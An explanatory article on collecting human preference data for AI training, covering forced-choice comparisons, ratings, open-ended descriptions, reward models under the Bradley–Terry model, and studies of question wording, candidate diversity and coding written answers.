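# Eliciting human preferences for AI training by description, drawing and forced choice

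## What preference data records and how a model learns from it

Preference data are records of what people want from an AI model. Developers train on these records because most people can recognise qualities such as clarity or tact, but nobody can write an exact rule for them. In most records, a person compared two outputs that a model had already produced and picked one. The best-known method for using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human preference.

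People can answer in other forms, and their answers then contain different information. Suppose a woman wants a summary of last night's city council meeting to read on her phone, about sixty words long, with the result of the budget vote first. That summary is her *target*, the output a person would want if they could have any, whether or not the question offers it. A developer can ask her about it using different forms of question, called *elicitation formats*.

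### One reader, four kinds of answer

In a *forced choice*, the developer shows a rater two or more options and she has to pick one. With exactly two options, this is called a *pairwise comparison*. Suppose the model has written two summaries, one of 120 words and one of 200. These form the *candidate set*, the outputs she compares. She picks the shorter one, and the developer records both texts and her choice. The record doesn't show whether she thought both were too long or would have preferred one half as long. It also doesn't include her reason, which may have had nothing to do with length. She may have rejected the longer summary because it left the most important fact until its last paragraph.

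A *rating* scores one output on a fixed scale, without comparing it to another. If a person gives a 120-word summary 2 out of 5, the rating records that she is dissatisfied, which a choice between two summaries could not. It doesn't record what is wrong with the summary, and another person's 2 may not mean the same thing.

She could also give an *open-ended description*, a written or spoken answer in her own words with no options supplied, such as "about sixty words, and put the vote first". This records the length and order she wants, even though no model has yet produced such a summary. It leaves out anything she didn't think to mention and the trade-off she would make if sixty words were too few for both the vote and the new bus fares.

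Or she could draw the page, with a big box at the top for the result, a few lines of text beneath, and a small photograph. A *drawing* captures positions and proportions that she might struggle to put into words, but almost nothing about wording. Somebody also has to decide whether three pencil lines stand for three sentences or just for "some text here". A similar method is *adjustment*, where she changes a finished page until it suits her, which leaves a record of both the original page and her final version.

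Comparisons can locate a target when the candidates fall on both sides of it. If someone wants 60-word summaries and the developer shows her 30 words against 60, and 60 against 90, her choices will soon point to 60. But if every candidate is too long, her choices fit "she wants 60 words" and "shorter is always better" equally well, and a model that learns the second rule might write ten-word summaries. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the general point that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternatives shown, and every candidate may be wrong.

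### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually start with a language model they have already trained to answer questions by imitating well-written answers. The model produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, and a person picks between them. The developer then uses the picks to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people will like an output and supplies the score for later training. In most implementations, according to Lambert, the reward model is a language model with one small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number.

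The language model then writes responses to further prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimising hard against it gives bad results. The woman with the phone, who judged two texts, has no part in this last stage. The reward model scores all the later texts, including ones unlike anything she or anyone else compared.

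A pick contains no number, so the developer needs a rule that connects picks with scores. The standard rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every option one score and derives the probability of each choice from the difference between two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two options and exp is the exponential function. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The prediction is 50% for equal scores, 88% for a two-point lead and 95% for a three-point lead.

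Training runs this calculation backwards, because the developer knows the picks and wants the scores. For each recorded pick, the formula yields the probability that the current scores assign to it, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With A one point ahead, a recorded pick of A adds a loss of 0.31 and a recorded pick of B adds 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. In effect it raises the scores of chosen texts and lowers those of rejected ones, and it makes the largest corrections where the prediction was furthest off. (Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, applies the same kind of pairwise data to the language model itself.)

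The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction, so the scale has no fixed zero and no level that means "good enough". The 120-word summary can get a high score just by being chosen over worse ones.

The 73% is also ambiguous. It could describe a hundred people of whom 73 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B, or a hundred people who hardly care and lean slightly towards A. A single pair of scores is the same in both cases, although a developer who knew which case applied might well build different products. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), lists a related limit of reward modelling: one reward model may fail to capture the values of a diverse society.

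### How comparisons became the standard

Early systems tended to learn from scores that people gave. In TAMER, which Lambert counts among the first approaches that resemble modern RLHF, people scored an agent's actions as it acted, and the system learned a reward model from those scores. Another option was demonstration, where a person performs the task and the machine copies it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons to avoid both demonstrations and scores. People cannot demonstrate everything they can recognise; few could steer a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike their own. The researchers also found that, in some domains, comparisons were easier for people to give than scores and just as useful for learning. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five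 seconds to answer, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The study used simulated robots and Atari games, so it does not show whether comparisons have the same advantage for essays.

Christiano and colleagues let contractors choose the better of two clips, call them equally good, or say they were impossible to compare. The database stored half a vote for each clip in a tie, and the researchers left out pairs that contractors couldn't compare. Anyone who inherits comparison data should find out what happened to such answers, since leaving them out makes people's preferences look more decisive than they were. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence, however large the difference in scores.

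Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, a model that followed written instructions. According to Lambert, that project used about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later in 2022, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

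To a large extent, these projects recorded the researchers' own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) collects the evidence from the original papers. Ziegler and colleagues explained the task to annotators (the people who label the data) partly through about a hundred comparisons that the researchers had made. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants by their agreement with the researchers and tended to turn away those who agreed less than 75% of the time. This is a sensible way to get annotators to apply a standard consistently. But an annotator who privately wanted a 200-word summary would have had to ignore that preference, and we can learn little from the resulting data about how many such people there were.

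### What developers collect in 2025 and 2026

Human preference data still consists mainly of comparisons, though annotators often record more than which response they prefer. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point scales with no midpoint. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and train the reward model only on whether A or B was preferred. Ratings of individual responses usually serve as supplementary information. Developers who train on them may first convert them into comparisons, for instance by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Users also provide preference data by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons or by choosing one of several generated images.

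AI models now supply a large share of the judgments, and price is much of the reason. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two responses using a written principle, and its choice replaces the human's. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. He also reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside them knows what mix of human and AI data they use.

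Written criteria, or *rubrics*, spread in late 2024 and 2025. A rubric is a list of checks for one particular prompt, such as "includes exactly five artifacts" or "each comes from a different culture", and an AI model marks each response against the list. A rubric resembles an open-ended description of a target, but a language model usually drafts it from the prompt. It therefore lists what a good answer would plausibly need, and it includes a reader's own requirement, such as a sixty-word limit, only if she included it in the prompt. Feedback in people's own words also exists as training data, but Lambert places it among the alternatives that developers have pursued in less detail.

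### Reading off a preference or making one up

All of this assumes that the person already has a preference to record. On the simplest account, she does, and she consults it and reports it, perhaps with some error. On the other account, she often has no preference until she is asked, and then builds an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. A preference that someone forms while answering, and that the question can therefore influence, is a *constructed preference*.

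In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued for this second account, drawing on two decades of experiments. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. About half chose each bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the risky one. If these people had a fixed preference between the bets, at most one of their two answers matched it. Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but give more weight to the odds when choosing.

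Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect with better incentives and tighter controls, but it mostly persisted. It did disappear in experimental markets where people faced the same decision repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Annotation work may involve a lot of repetition, but annotators seldom learn that two of their answers conflict, and even more rarely lose money for it.

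Casino bets are quite different from news summaries, so evidence from AI training data matters more here. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In about 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

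Ghafouri and colleagues read these two cases differently. They call the greeting a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter, because there is so little in "Hi there!" to have an opinion about. The Kanye reply they class as a constructed preference: it could look balanced one day and evasive the next. That seems plausible to me-

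## Collecting forced choices

A forced choice gets an answer from everyone, including people who have no opinion about the options and people whose opinion changes from day to day. The data therefore depends heavily on how the developer sets up the question. The choice of options matters most, because no later analysis can recover a preference for an option that nobody saw. The wording, the number of options, and whether people may answer "equal" or "neither" matter next. Smaller decisions include whether to ask how strong a preference is, what order to show the options in, and whether to ask for reasons.

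### Why developers like comparisons

Comparisons can be very quick, as Christiano and colleagues found with short video clips. They also seem to take less effort than finer-grained questions. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people teach a robot how to serve a drink. In some rounds people chose between videos of two movements, and in others they placed a slider between the two. Participants rated choosing as slightly but consistently easier. The groups were small, with 18 and 14 people, and the choice included an "About Equal" button, which probably made it easier. Comparing text is slower, since most people need well over a minute to read two 200-word answers.

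Forced choices also don't require raters to share a scale. If one person rates almost everything 2 or 3 out of 5 and another rates almost everything 4 or 5, their ratings of the same summary can differ by two points even when they agree about which of two summaries is better. They would both pick the same summary if asked to choose between the two.

Probably the best argument for forced choice is that people can recognise quality they couldn't produce, which Christiano and colleagues argued about robots. Touvron and colleagues (2023) applied it to text in *Llama 2*, Meta's report on a family of language models it released that year. They argued that a model that imitates human answers is limited by the writing skill of the people who supply them, whereas an annotator can usefully compare two answers that are both better than anything she could write. However, they said they collected binary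 comparisons because the format let them cover a wider variety of prompts. The argument is weaker where judging is itself hard, as with long mathematical proofs, where few people can tell which of two is correct.

Each forced choice gives the developer very little information. Wilde and colleagues point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit, the amount in a single yes or no.

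### Generating the candidates

The answers people choose between usually come from running a model several times on the same prompt. The model picks each word partly at random, so the answers vary in wording, but often in little else. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. When researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, all four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind, so someone who wanted a firm push back to work had no suitable reply to choose.

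That example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta that measured how much is lost through this sameness. To describe how people differ, the researchers borrowed two dimensions from political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from *traditional* values (religion, family, authority) to *secular-rational* ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

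The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as a request for productivity hacks or for help talking to one's mother, and chose the reply they preferred from four short ones under each prompt. The researchers had selected three of the replies by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one "balanced" reply between them. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

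Zhang and colleagues scored each pick as 0 (traditional or survival), 0.5 (balanced) or 1 (secular-rational or self-expression) and averaged each person's picks on each dimension. Within every country, people's scores varied widely on both dimensions, with the largest concentration near "balanced". The countries differed little from one another, possibly because the prompts were so ordinary.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, collected 20 replies per prompt from each, and had GPT-4o judge where each reply fell relative to the balanced one. On the hand-picked replies, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way, though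 less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case where someone picked the default Llama reply. That reply was the most popular option, with 61% of picks in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The 41% is therefore not the share of people whom current models satisfy. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for dropping the default, since it usually reflected self-expression or secular-rational values and so gave that side two options against one. When they put the default picks back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial number of people in each country still fell on the survival side, and the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

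Dropping those picks also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if Americans chose the default 61% of the time on them too, a typical American's two scores together rest on five or six picks. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies would average "balanced" in the long run but could easily land far to either side after three picks. A population of such people would produce one peak near "balanced" and plenty of people in every corner, which is roughly the pattern the researchers found. The respondents clearly weren't picking at random overall, since they chose the default so often, but some of the variety in their scores is probably noise.

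The survey was itself a forced choice among replies that the researchers had curated, so it could show differences between people only along the dimensions built into those replies. All the replies were two or three sentences long, so a person who wanted a full page could not express that preference. The researchers had partly guarded against this in a pilot with about 200 people per country. Participants could describe a different reply if none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own preferred replies to four more prompts. The researchers learned from the pilot that these two dimensions separated people best.

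#### Asking for different answers

For anyone generating candidates, the most important result is that a model's replies varied little in the values they expressed. When a model produced four replies independently at temperature one, only 15% of sets included a traditional reply and only 30% included one expressing survival values, averaged across models. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, since more random wording doesn't necessarily bring more varied values.

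Zhang and colleagues fixed much of this by asking one model to write all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call the method *negatively correlated sampling* because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. In independent sampling, the model writes each reply separately, so it gives its most likely answer four times. Under the new instruction, 60% of sets included a traditional reply and 53% a survival one, although the instruction named neither. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator now included a suggestion to try the task for just five minutes and a remark that life isn't all about productivity.

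To see whether this helps training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations, and built three sets of candidates. One came from a single Llama model sampled independently, one from the 21 models that PRISM had originally used, and one from the single Llama model under the diversity instruction. GPT-4o played the part of a rater who always wants the most traditional reply, or the most secular-rational one, and so on. Then they trained two Llama models on its picks in four ways:

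- *Prompt steering* leaves the model unchanged and puts ten of the chosen replies in front of each new prompt.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the chosen replies.
- *Direct preference optimization* trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected replies.
- *Group relative policy optimization* is a form of reinforcement learning in which, here, the GPT-4o judge compared the model's new replies with ones from the dataset.

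The table gives the results for the larger model and two of the four values. Each figure is the percentage of contests in which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's, so 50% means the judge preferred neither model overall.

| Training method | Traditional: one model | Traditional: 21 models | Traditional: diverse set | Secular-rational: one model | Secular-rational: 21 models | Secular-rational: diverse set |
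|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5 | 51.6 | 58.5 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 55.3 |
| Direct preference optimization | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 61.6 | 58.9 | 79.4 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, because all 21 tend to express similar values. The secular-rational columns are more surprising, since models express those values anyway, but when all four replies are equally secular, a rater has no basis for choosing between them and her picks teach the model nothing. The diverse candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 settings (two models, four methods and four values). The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where the 21-model set did better, though neither set got the model to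 50%.

GPT-4o, rather than a person, picked the replies and scored the trained models in this experiment. On a test of 120 comparisons, it matched the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. This setup is adequate for testing whether a preference known to exist can be trained into a model using a given set of candidates, but it doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models.

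A developer who copies the method should specify the kind of variety she wants. An instruction about values won't produce summaries of 30, 60, 120 and 200 words, so she has to ask for those lengths. She should also check the results, since 40% of the diverse sets still contained no traditional reply. Some replies also include a label for their position. One of Llama's began "As someone who values productivity", and a rater might choose it for that label and ignore the advice. When Zhang and colleagues later collected their full dataset, they told the model not to open with such phrases.

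Bad candidates are easiest to catch before anyone rates them. Someone can read twenty sets and write down how the options in each differ. If they usually differ mainly in wording, the ratings won't be very useful. Later signs are less specific: many ties, nearly even splits on most pairs, and a trained model that behaves much like the original.

### Wording the question

Asking "Which do you prefer?" leaves people to decide what to judge, even though the question sounds neutral. Suppose one assistant has spent ten minutes drafting half a report, and another has spent the same time finding out which report the user needs. The first has produced more so far, but the second may have made the better decision.

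Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this ambiguity with a driving game. A van moves across a grid, losing at least one point per step. It gains one point for collecting a coin and 50 for reaching the destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes. A route that collects a coin but gets no closer to the destination has a higher score so far than one that skips the coin and heads straight there, even though the second route shows better decisions. RLHF systems for this sort of task usually assume that people judge routes by the score so far. The researchers tried to get people to apply one criterion or the other, and compared how well each criterion predicted their choices and those of a control group.

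They first displayed the relevant numbers next to each route, without telling anyone to use them. This works only as a demonstration, because a developer who already had those numbers wouldn't need to ask people. In a second experiment, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise with feedback. In a variant, they taught people in the van game and then collected their choices in a different game with a spaceship. Finally, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

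| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards "score so far" | Shift towards "better decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No difference |
| Changed the question only | 9 | Yes, small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

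Wording had an effect, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call it relatively small. They also tested the new questions in a version of the game where tunnels moved the van to random places. There, neither question shifted people significantly towards the criterion it was meant for, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", shifted them significantly towards the other criterion. Someone reading that question beforehand might not have predicted this, which is a good reason to test a wording on raters first.

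The wording experiment also provides weak evidence. It had nine people per group, and the statistical tests treated each of their roughly 450 choices as a separate observation, so one or two unusual people could have had a lot of influence. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. These exclusions may well have been necessary, and developers who skip such checks will presumably get noisier answers.

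Training had a much clearer effect, though it is harder to interpret. The trained groups also got a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so they were in effect adding up scores. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they'd learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The "score so far" group averaged 4.2 and the other group 6.3. People will apply a rule they only half accept. A developer who wants a consistent standard can use this, as OpenAI did when it screened annotators by their agreement with its researchers. But such training gets in the way if the developer wants to know what the raters themselves would like. Zhang and colleagues instead told the annotators for their dataset to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

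An easy way to check the effect of a question's wording is to give two versions to random halves of the raters and compare the results pair by pair. If the winner often changes, the raters are treating the two versions as different questions. Anyone who later uses the data also needs the exact wording and the instructions that came before it.

### How many options to show

A choice between two options is the easiest to read and fits the Bradley–Terry model directly. A choice among four provides more information per answer, at most two bits instead of one, and makes the rater more likely to find something close to her target. Zhang and colleagues used four options throughout and, for training, turned each answer into three pairs, in which the chosen reply was preferred to each of the others.

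Those three pairs give less information than three separate comparisons. They all have the same winner, and they don't show how the rater would have ordered the three losers, so a close second choice is treated the same as a reply she hated. Reading time also grows. Four 200-word answers come to 800 words per question, and people may start to skim.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If a set has two secular replies and one traditional one, people who want a secular reply split between the two, so the traditional reply can come first even if most people don't want it. Counting how often either secular reply wins overstates support for them, because a person picking at random would choose one two-thirds of the time. This imbalance led Zhang and colleagues to set the default reply aside in their survey.

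Signs of skimming include very short answer times, a preference for one position on the screen and failed attention tests. During training for the full dataset, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests with only one relevant reply. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, while three of the four replies were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

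### "Equal", "neither" and "can't tell"

A strict forced choice turns "equal," "neither" and "can't tell" into a vote for one side, though the three answers mean different things. The woman who wants a sixty-word summary of the council meeting might call two sixty-word versions equal. If the versions were 120 and 200 words long, she'd say neither, and if both were in a language she can't read, she'd say she can't tell.

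The main reason to allow "equal" is that it helps the developer tell indifference from real disagreement, which can otherwise produce the same even split. In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, a system also learned slightly better from choices that allowed "About Equal" than from strict ones. The reason to leave it out is that raters can choose it to avoid thinking. A rater who marks 40% of pairs equal, when everyone else who saw those pairs marks 10%, is probably doing this.

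"Can't tell" answers can also be a sign that the question is vague. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the control group gave this answer on 27 of 500 pairs. People taught to compare scores gave it on 3, and those taught the other criterion on 9. Everyone saw the same routes, so most of the control group's 27 answers were probably given because "prefer" is vague. The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of the analysis.

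Letting people answer "neither" can change which option wins. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson studied this with consumer products in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003). When people could choose nothing, options that were average on every attribute lost more share than the others, and people were less drawn to a compromise between two extremes. People who can't decide seem to settle for the middle option when they have to pick something, but would rather pick nothing. If people treat chatbot replies the same way, a forced choice that includes a "balanced" reply in every set, like the one in the five-country survey, will overstate how many people want balance.

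The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for "neither" answers, but they are still worth collecting. If a third of raters reject both options on a prompt, the developer should generate new ones before paying for more comparisons.

### Adding a scale for strength

Many developers also ask how much better the chosen option is. Touvron and colleagues, for example, had annotators say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. This distinguishes a tiny preference from an overwhelming one, which a choice alone would record identically.

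Wilde and colleagues tested a fine-grained slider with 21 positions, from a strong preference for one robot movement to a strong preference for the other. After ten questions in each format, the preferences learned from the slider predicted a person's later answers better than those learned from choices with an "About Equal" option (p < 0.001). Those later answers were also given on the slider, which probably gave it an advantage. When participants watched the robot movement that each format produced, they rated the two about the same. They didn't find the slider more expressive either, which surprised the researchers.

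A strength scale also brings back the problem of shared scales. One person pushes the slider to the end for a modest improvement, while another keeps it near the middle for everything. Wilde and colleagues accounted for this by giving each person their own setting in the model. Averaging the raw positions will give extra weight to people who favor the extremes. A developer can spot them by plotting each rater's answers separately. Some raters will use only the two ends, so for them the scale is a forced choice that takes longer.

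For a small project, a three- or four-step scale seems a reasonable compromise. The evidence for the slider's advantage comes from a robot task with a few known features, and there's no strong reason to expect that advantage to carry over to essays.

### Randomising the order

Some raters tend to favour the option they see first. If the new model's answer is always on the left, the developer can't separate this habit from a preference for the new model, so she should randomise which option goes on which side. She should also randomise the order in which each rater sees the pairs, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did both. AI judges need a similar precaution. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every pair twice, once in each order, and in the training experiment they recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted.

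If the options are placed at random, the left one should win about half the time. Over 1,000 pairs, its share will usually fall between 47% and 53% by chance, so 56% means that some raters are favouring a side. Random placement stops this bias from helping either model, but the affected answers are still noise. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped will show which raters are responsible.

### Asking for a reason

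A one-sentence explanation can show why an annotator made a choice. One annotator for Zhang and colleagues wrote that she had chosen a reply "for its measured advice" and because it recognised that children develop at their own pace. Without her explanation, a developer might have guessed that she liked the reply's length or tone. Explanations also show when an annotator has misread the question.

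Written reasons take time to write, and someone has to read them. The researchers' full dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and 44% of the comparisons come with a written reason. In the main phase, they asked for one on 28% of annotations and had auditors check samples, removing people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. Asking for reasons on only some questions also lets a developer test whether having to justify a choice pushes people towards whichever option is easier to defend. She can decide at random when to ask, tell people before they choose, and compare the choices made with and without a reason.

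Asking for reasons can also change who takes part. Zhang and colleagues required reasons in English, even from annotators rating replies in Hindi or Portuguese, so that managers could audit them. The task instructions were also in English, and the company that supplied the annotators screened for some English proficiency. The researchers acknowledge that their data may not represent places where people speak no English, and suspect that the requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

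## Collecting written and spoken descriptions

When people explain a choice, they are still talking about options that somebody else supplied. An open-ended description isn't limited to those options, but it takes more work to analyze because someone has to interpret each answer before counting it.

The best worked example of the procedure is *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which uses PRISM, the dataset whose chatbot scores Ghafouri and colleagues examined. PRISM also contains a survey with one open question about how AI should behave. The paper analyses all 1,500 answers, which came from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries.

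### Wording the question

The survey told people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, whatever the task. They had to use two to five sentences of their own to describe the traits it should have. They could also say what they didn't want to see and how the model should adapt to different contexts, such as "professional assistance vs. storytelling".

Inviting people to mention dislikes was a good idea, and 18% of them objected to a model that takes sides or tries to influence its users. Including the example was riskier, because people who wanted the model to adapt often mentioned professional settings and storytelling, and it's hard to know how many would have thought of these unaided. A developer can leave examples out or take them from an unrelated topic.

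A question about AI in general gets general answers, such as "be truthful". To learn about one kind of output, it's better to ask about one occasion: "You missed last night's council meeting and want to read about it on your phone. Describe the summary you would most like to get, and anything you wouldn't want in it." The answers should include details such as length and order, though only for that occasion. Ten trial answers will usually show whether the question works. If most people write "a clear summary", the question is too broad.

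The median PRISM respondent took only 13 minutes to finish the whole survey of about 20 questions, and the open answers averaged 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat these answers as "top of mind" preferences, shaped by whatever the person had recently read or experienced. For example, only 30 of the 1,500 people asked for privacy, but that doesn't mean nearly everyone else is indifferent to it.

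The researchers think people probably leave out things they want but already get, because they take them for granted. But to the researchers' surprise, 22% of people asked for politeness, even though most chatbots are already polite. A simple remedy is to ask directly about each feature on a list after the open question. The list should appear on a later screen so that it can't influence the description, and the developer should store the two sets of answers separately.

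### One answer or an interview

Collecting a single written answer from each person costs less than interviewing them, and everyone responds to the same wording. But an interviewer can ask what a person meant, which matters most when people rely on vague words.

Truthfulness is a good example. It was the most common request in PRISM, made by 729 people (49%), and nobody rejected it. No other value reached a quarter. But the people who explained what they meant wanted different things:

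- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- Some wanted to see all sides, so that they could make up their own minds.
- A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted claims that are unpopular or that "political correctness" discourages.

On a disputed topic, a reply that gives only the expert consensus might please the first group and annoy the last. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture what these people want. That may be right, but most of the people who asked for truth used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Their answers don't show which meaning they had in mind or whether they would object to any of the others, which one follow-up question could have settled.

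A follow-up question shouldn't suggest an answer. If the woman who missed the council meeting says she wants a summary she can trust, an interviewer can ask "What would make you trust it?" If he asks "Do you mean it should cite its sources?", she may agree because that sounds sensible, and he will record a constructed preference. Asking for an example of a summary she did or didn't trust also helps. He can stop once a stranger could tell from her answers which of two summaries she would prefer.

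Follow-ups can also help people who find writing difficult. In PRISM, people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. They may want it more, or it may come to mind more easily when they write. The researchers warn that differences between groups might not appear if someone asked everyone directly. Comparing answer lengths across groups is a quick check, since a group that writes less will tend to mention fewer things.

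Speaking may be easier than typing for some people, but *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of interviews led by language models, found that text and voice brought out different styles of answer. Developers who offer both should record which one each person used. They should also keep the audio, if people consent, because transcription software makes mistakes. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them mainly for studies that need little probing, so they are poorly suited to drawing out vague preferences.

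### Building a codebook

*Coding* means sorting open-ended answers into categories using a written list of definitions called the *codebook*. A developer can build the codebook from the answers or borrow one from earlier research. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale combined the two. One researcher read every answer and labelled 400 of them freely to learn what people talked about. The researchers then adapted ValueCompass, an existing list based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They added codes for sounding human and for seeking a relationship with the user, and redefined three others, including "social order", which came to mean the guardrails that restrict what an AI will say.

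A borrowed list of codes makes studies easier to compare, but it may not fit the answers. Nobody in PRISM asked for an AI with "inner harmony", one of the values on the list. The list also had no code for specific requests about brevity or style, which the researchers left out because they were interested in broader instructions, so the woman's request for sixty words would not have been coded. A team that builds a summariser should develop its codes from the answers.

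Every code needs a definition because its name alone can mislead. The ValueCompass code "National Security Family", for example, covers keeping people free from danger, so it included requests that a chatbot not encourage self-harm. It helps to add one example that fits the definition and one that narrowly doesn't.

### Coding one answer

Suppose the woman writes, "About sixty words, with the budget vote first. Don't tell me what you think of it unless I ask. I need to be able to trust it." The table codes her answer with an invented codebook and the scale that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used. Each feature is coded 1 if she wants it, −1 if she wants the opposite, 0 if her answer is mixed or unclear, and N/A if she doesn't mention it.

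| Code and definition | Her words | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: under 100 words | "About sixty words" | 1 | None |
| Result first: opens with the main decision | "with the budget vote first" | 1 | None |
| Opinion: gives the model's own view | "Don't tell me what you think of it" | −1 | Unless she asks |
| Sourced: says where its facts come from | "I need to be able to trust it" | 0 | None |
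| Friendly: uses a warm tone | None | N/A | None |

"Friendly" gets N/A because she said nothing about tone, and a 0 would wrongly suggest she had mixed feelings. The condition has its own column because a developer who saw only a −1 would think she never wants the model's opinion. "Trust" gets a 0 under "Sourced" because she might mean sources, accuracy or neutrality. If an interviewer had asked what she meant and she'd said "I want to know where the figures come from", the score would be 1.

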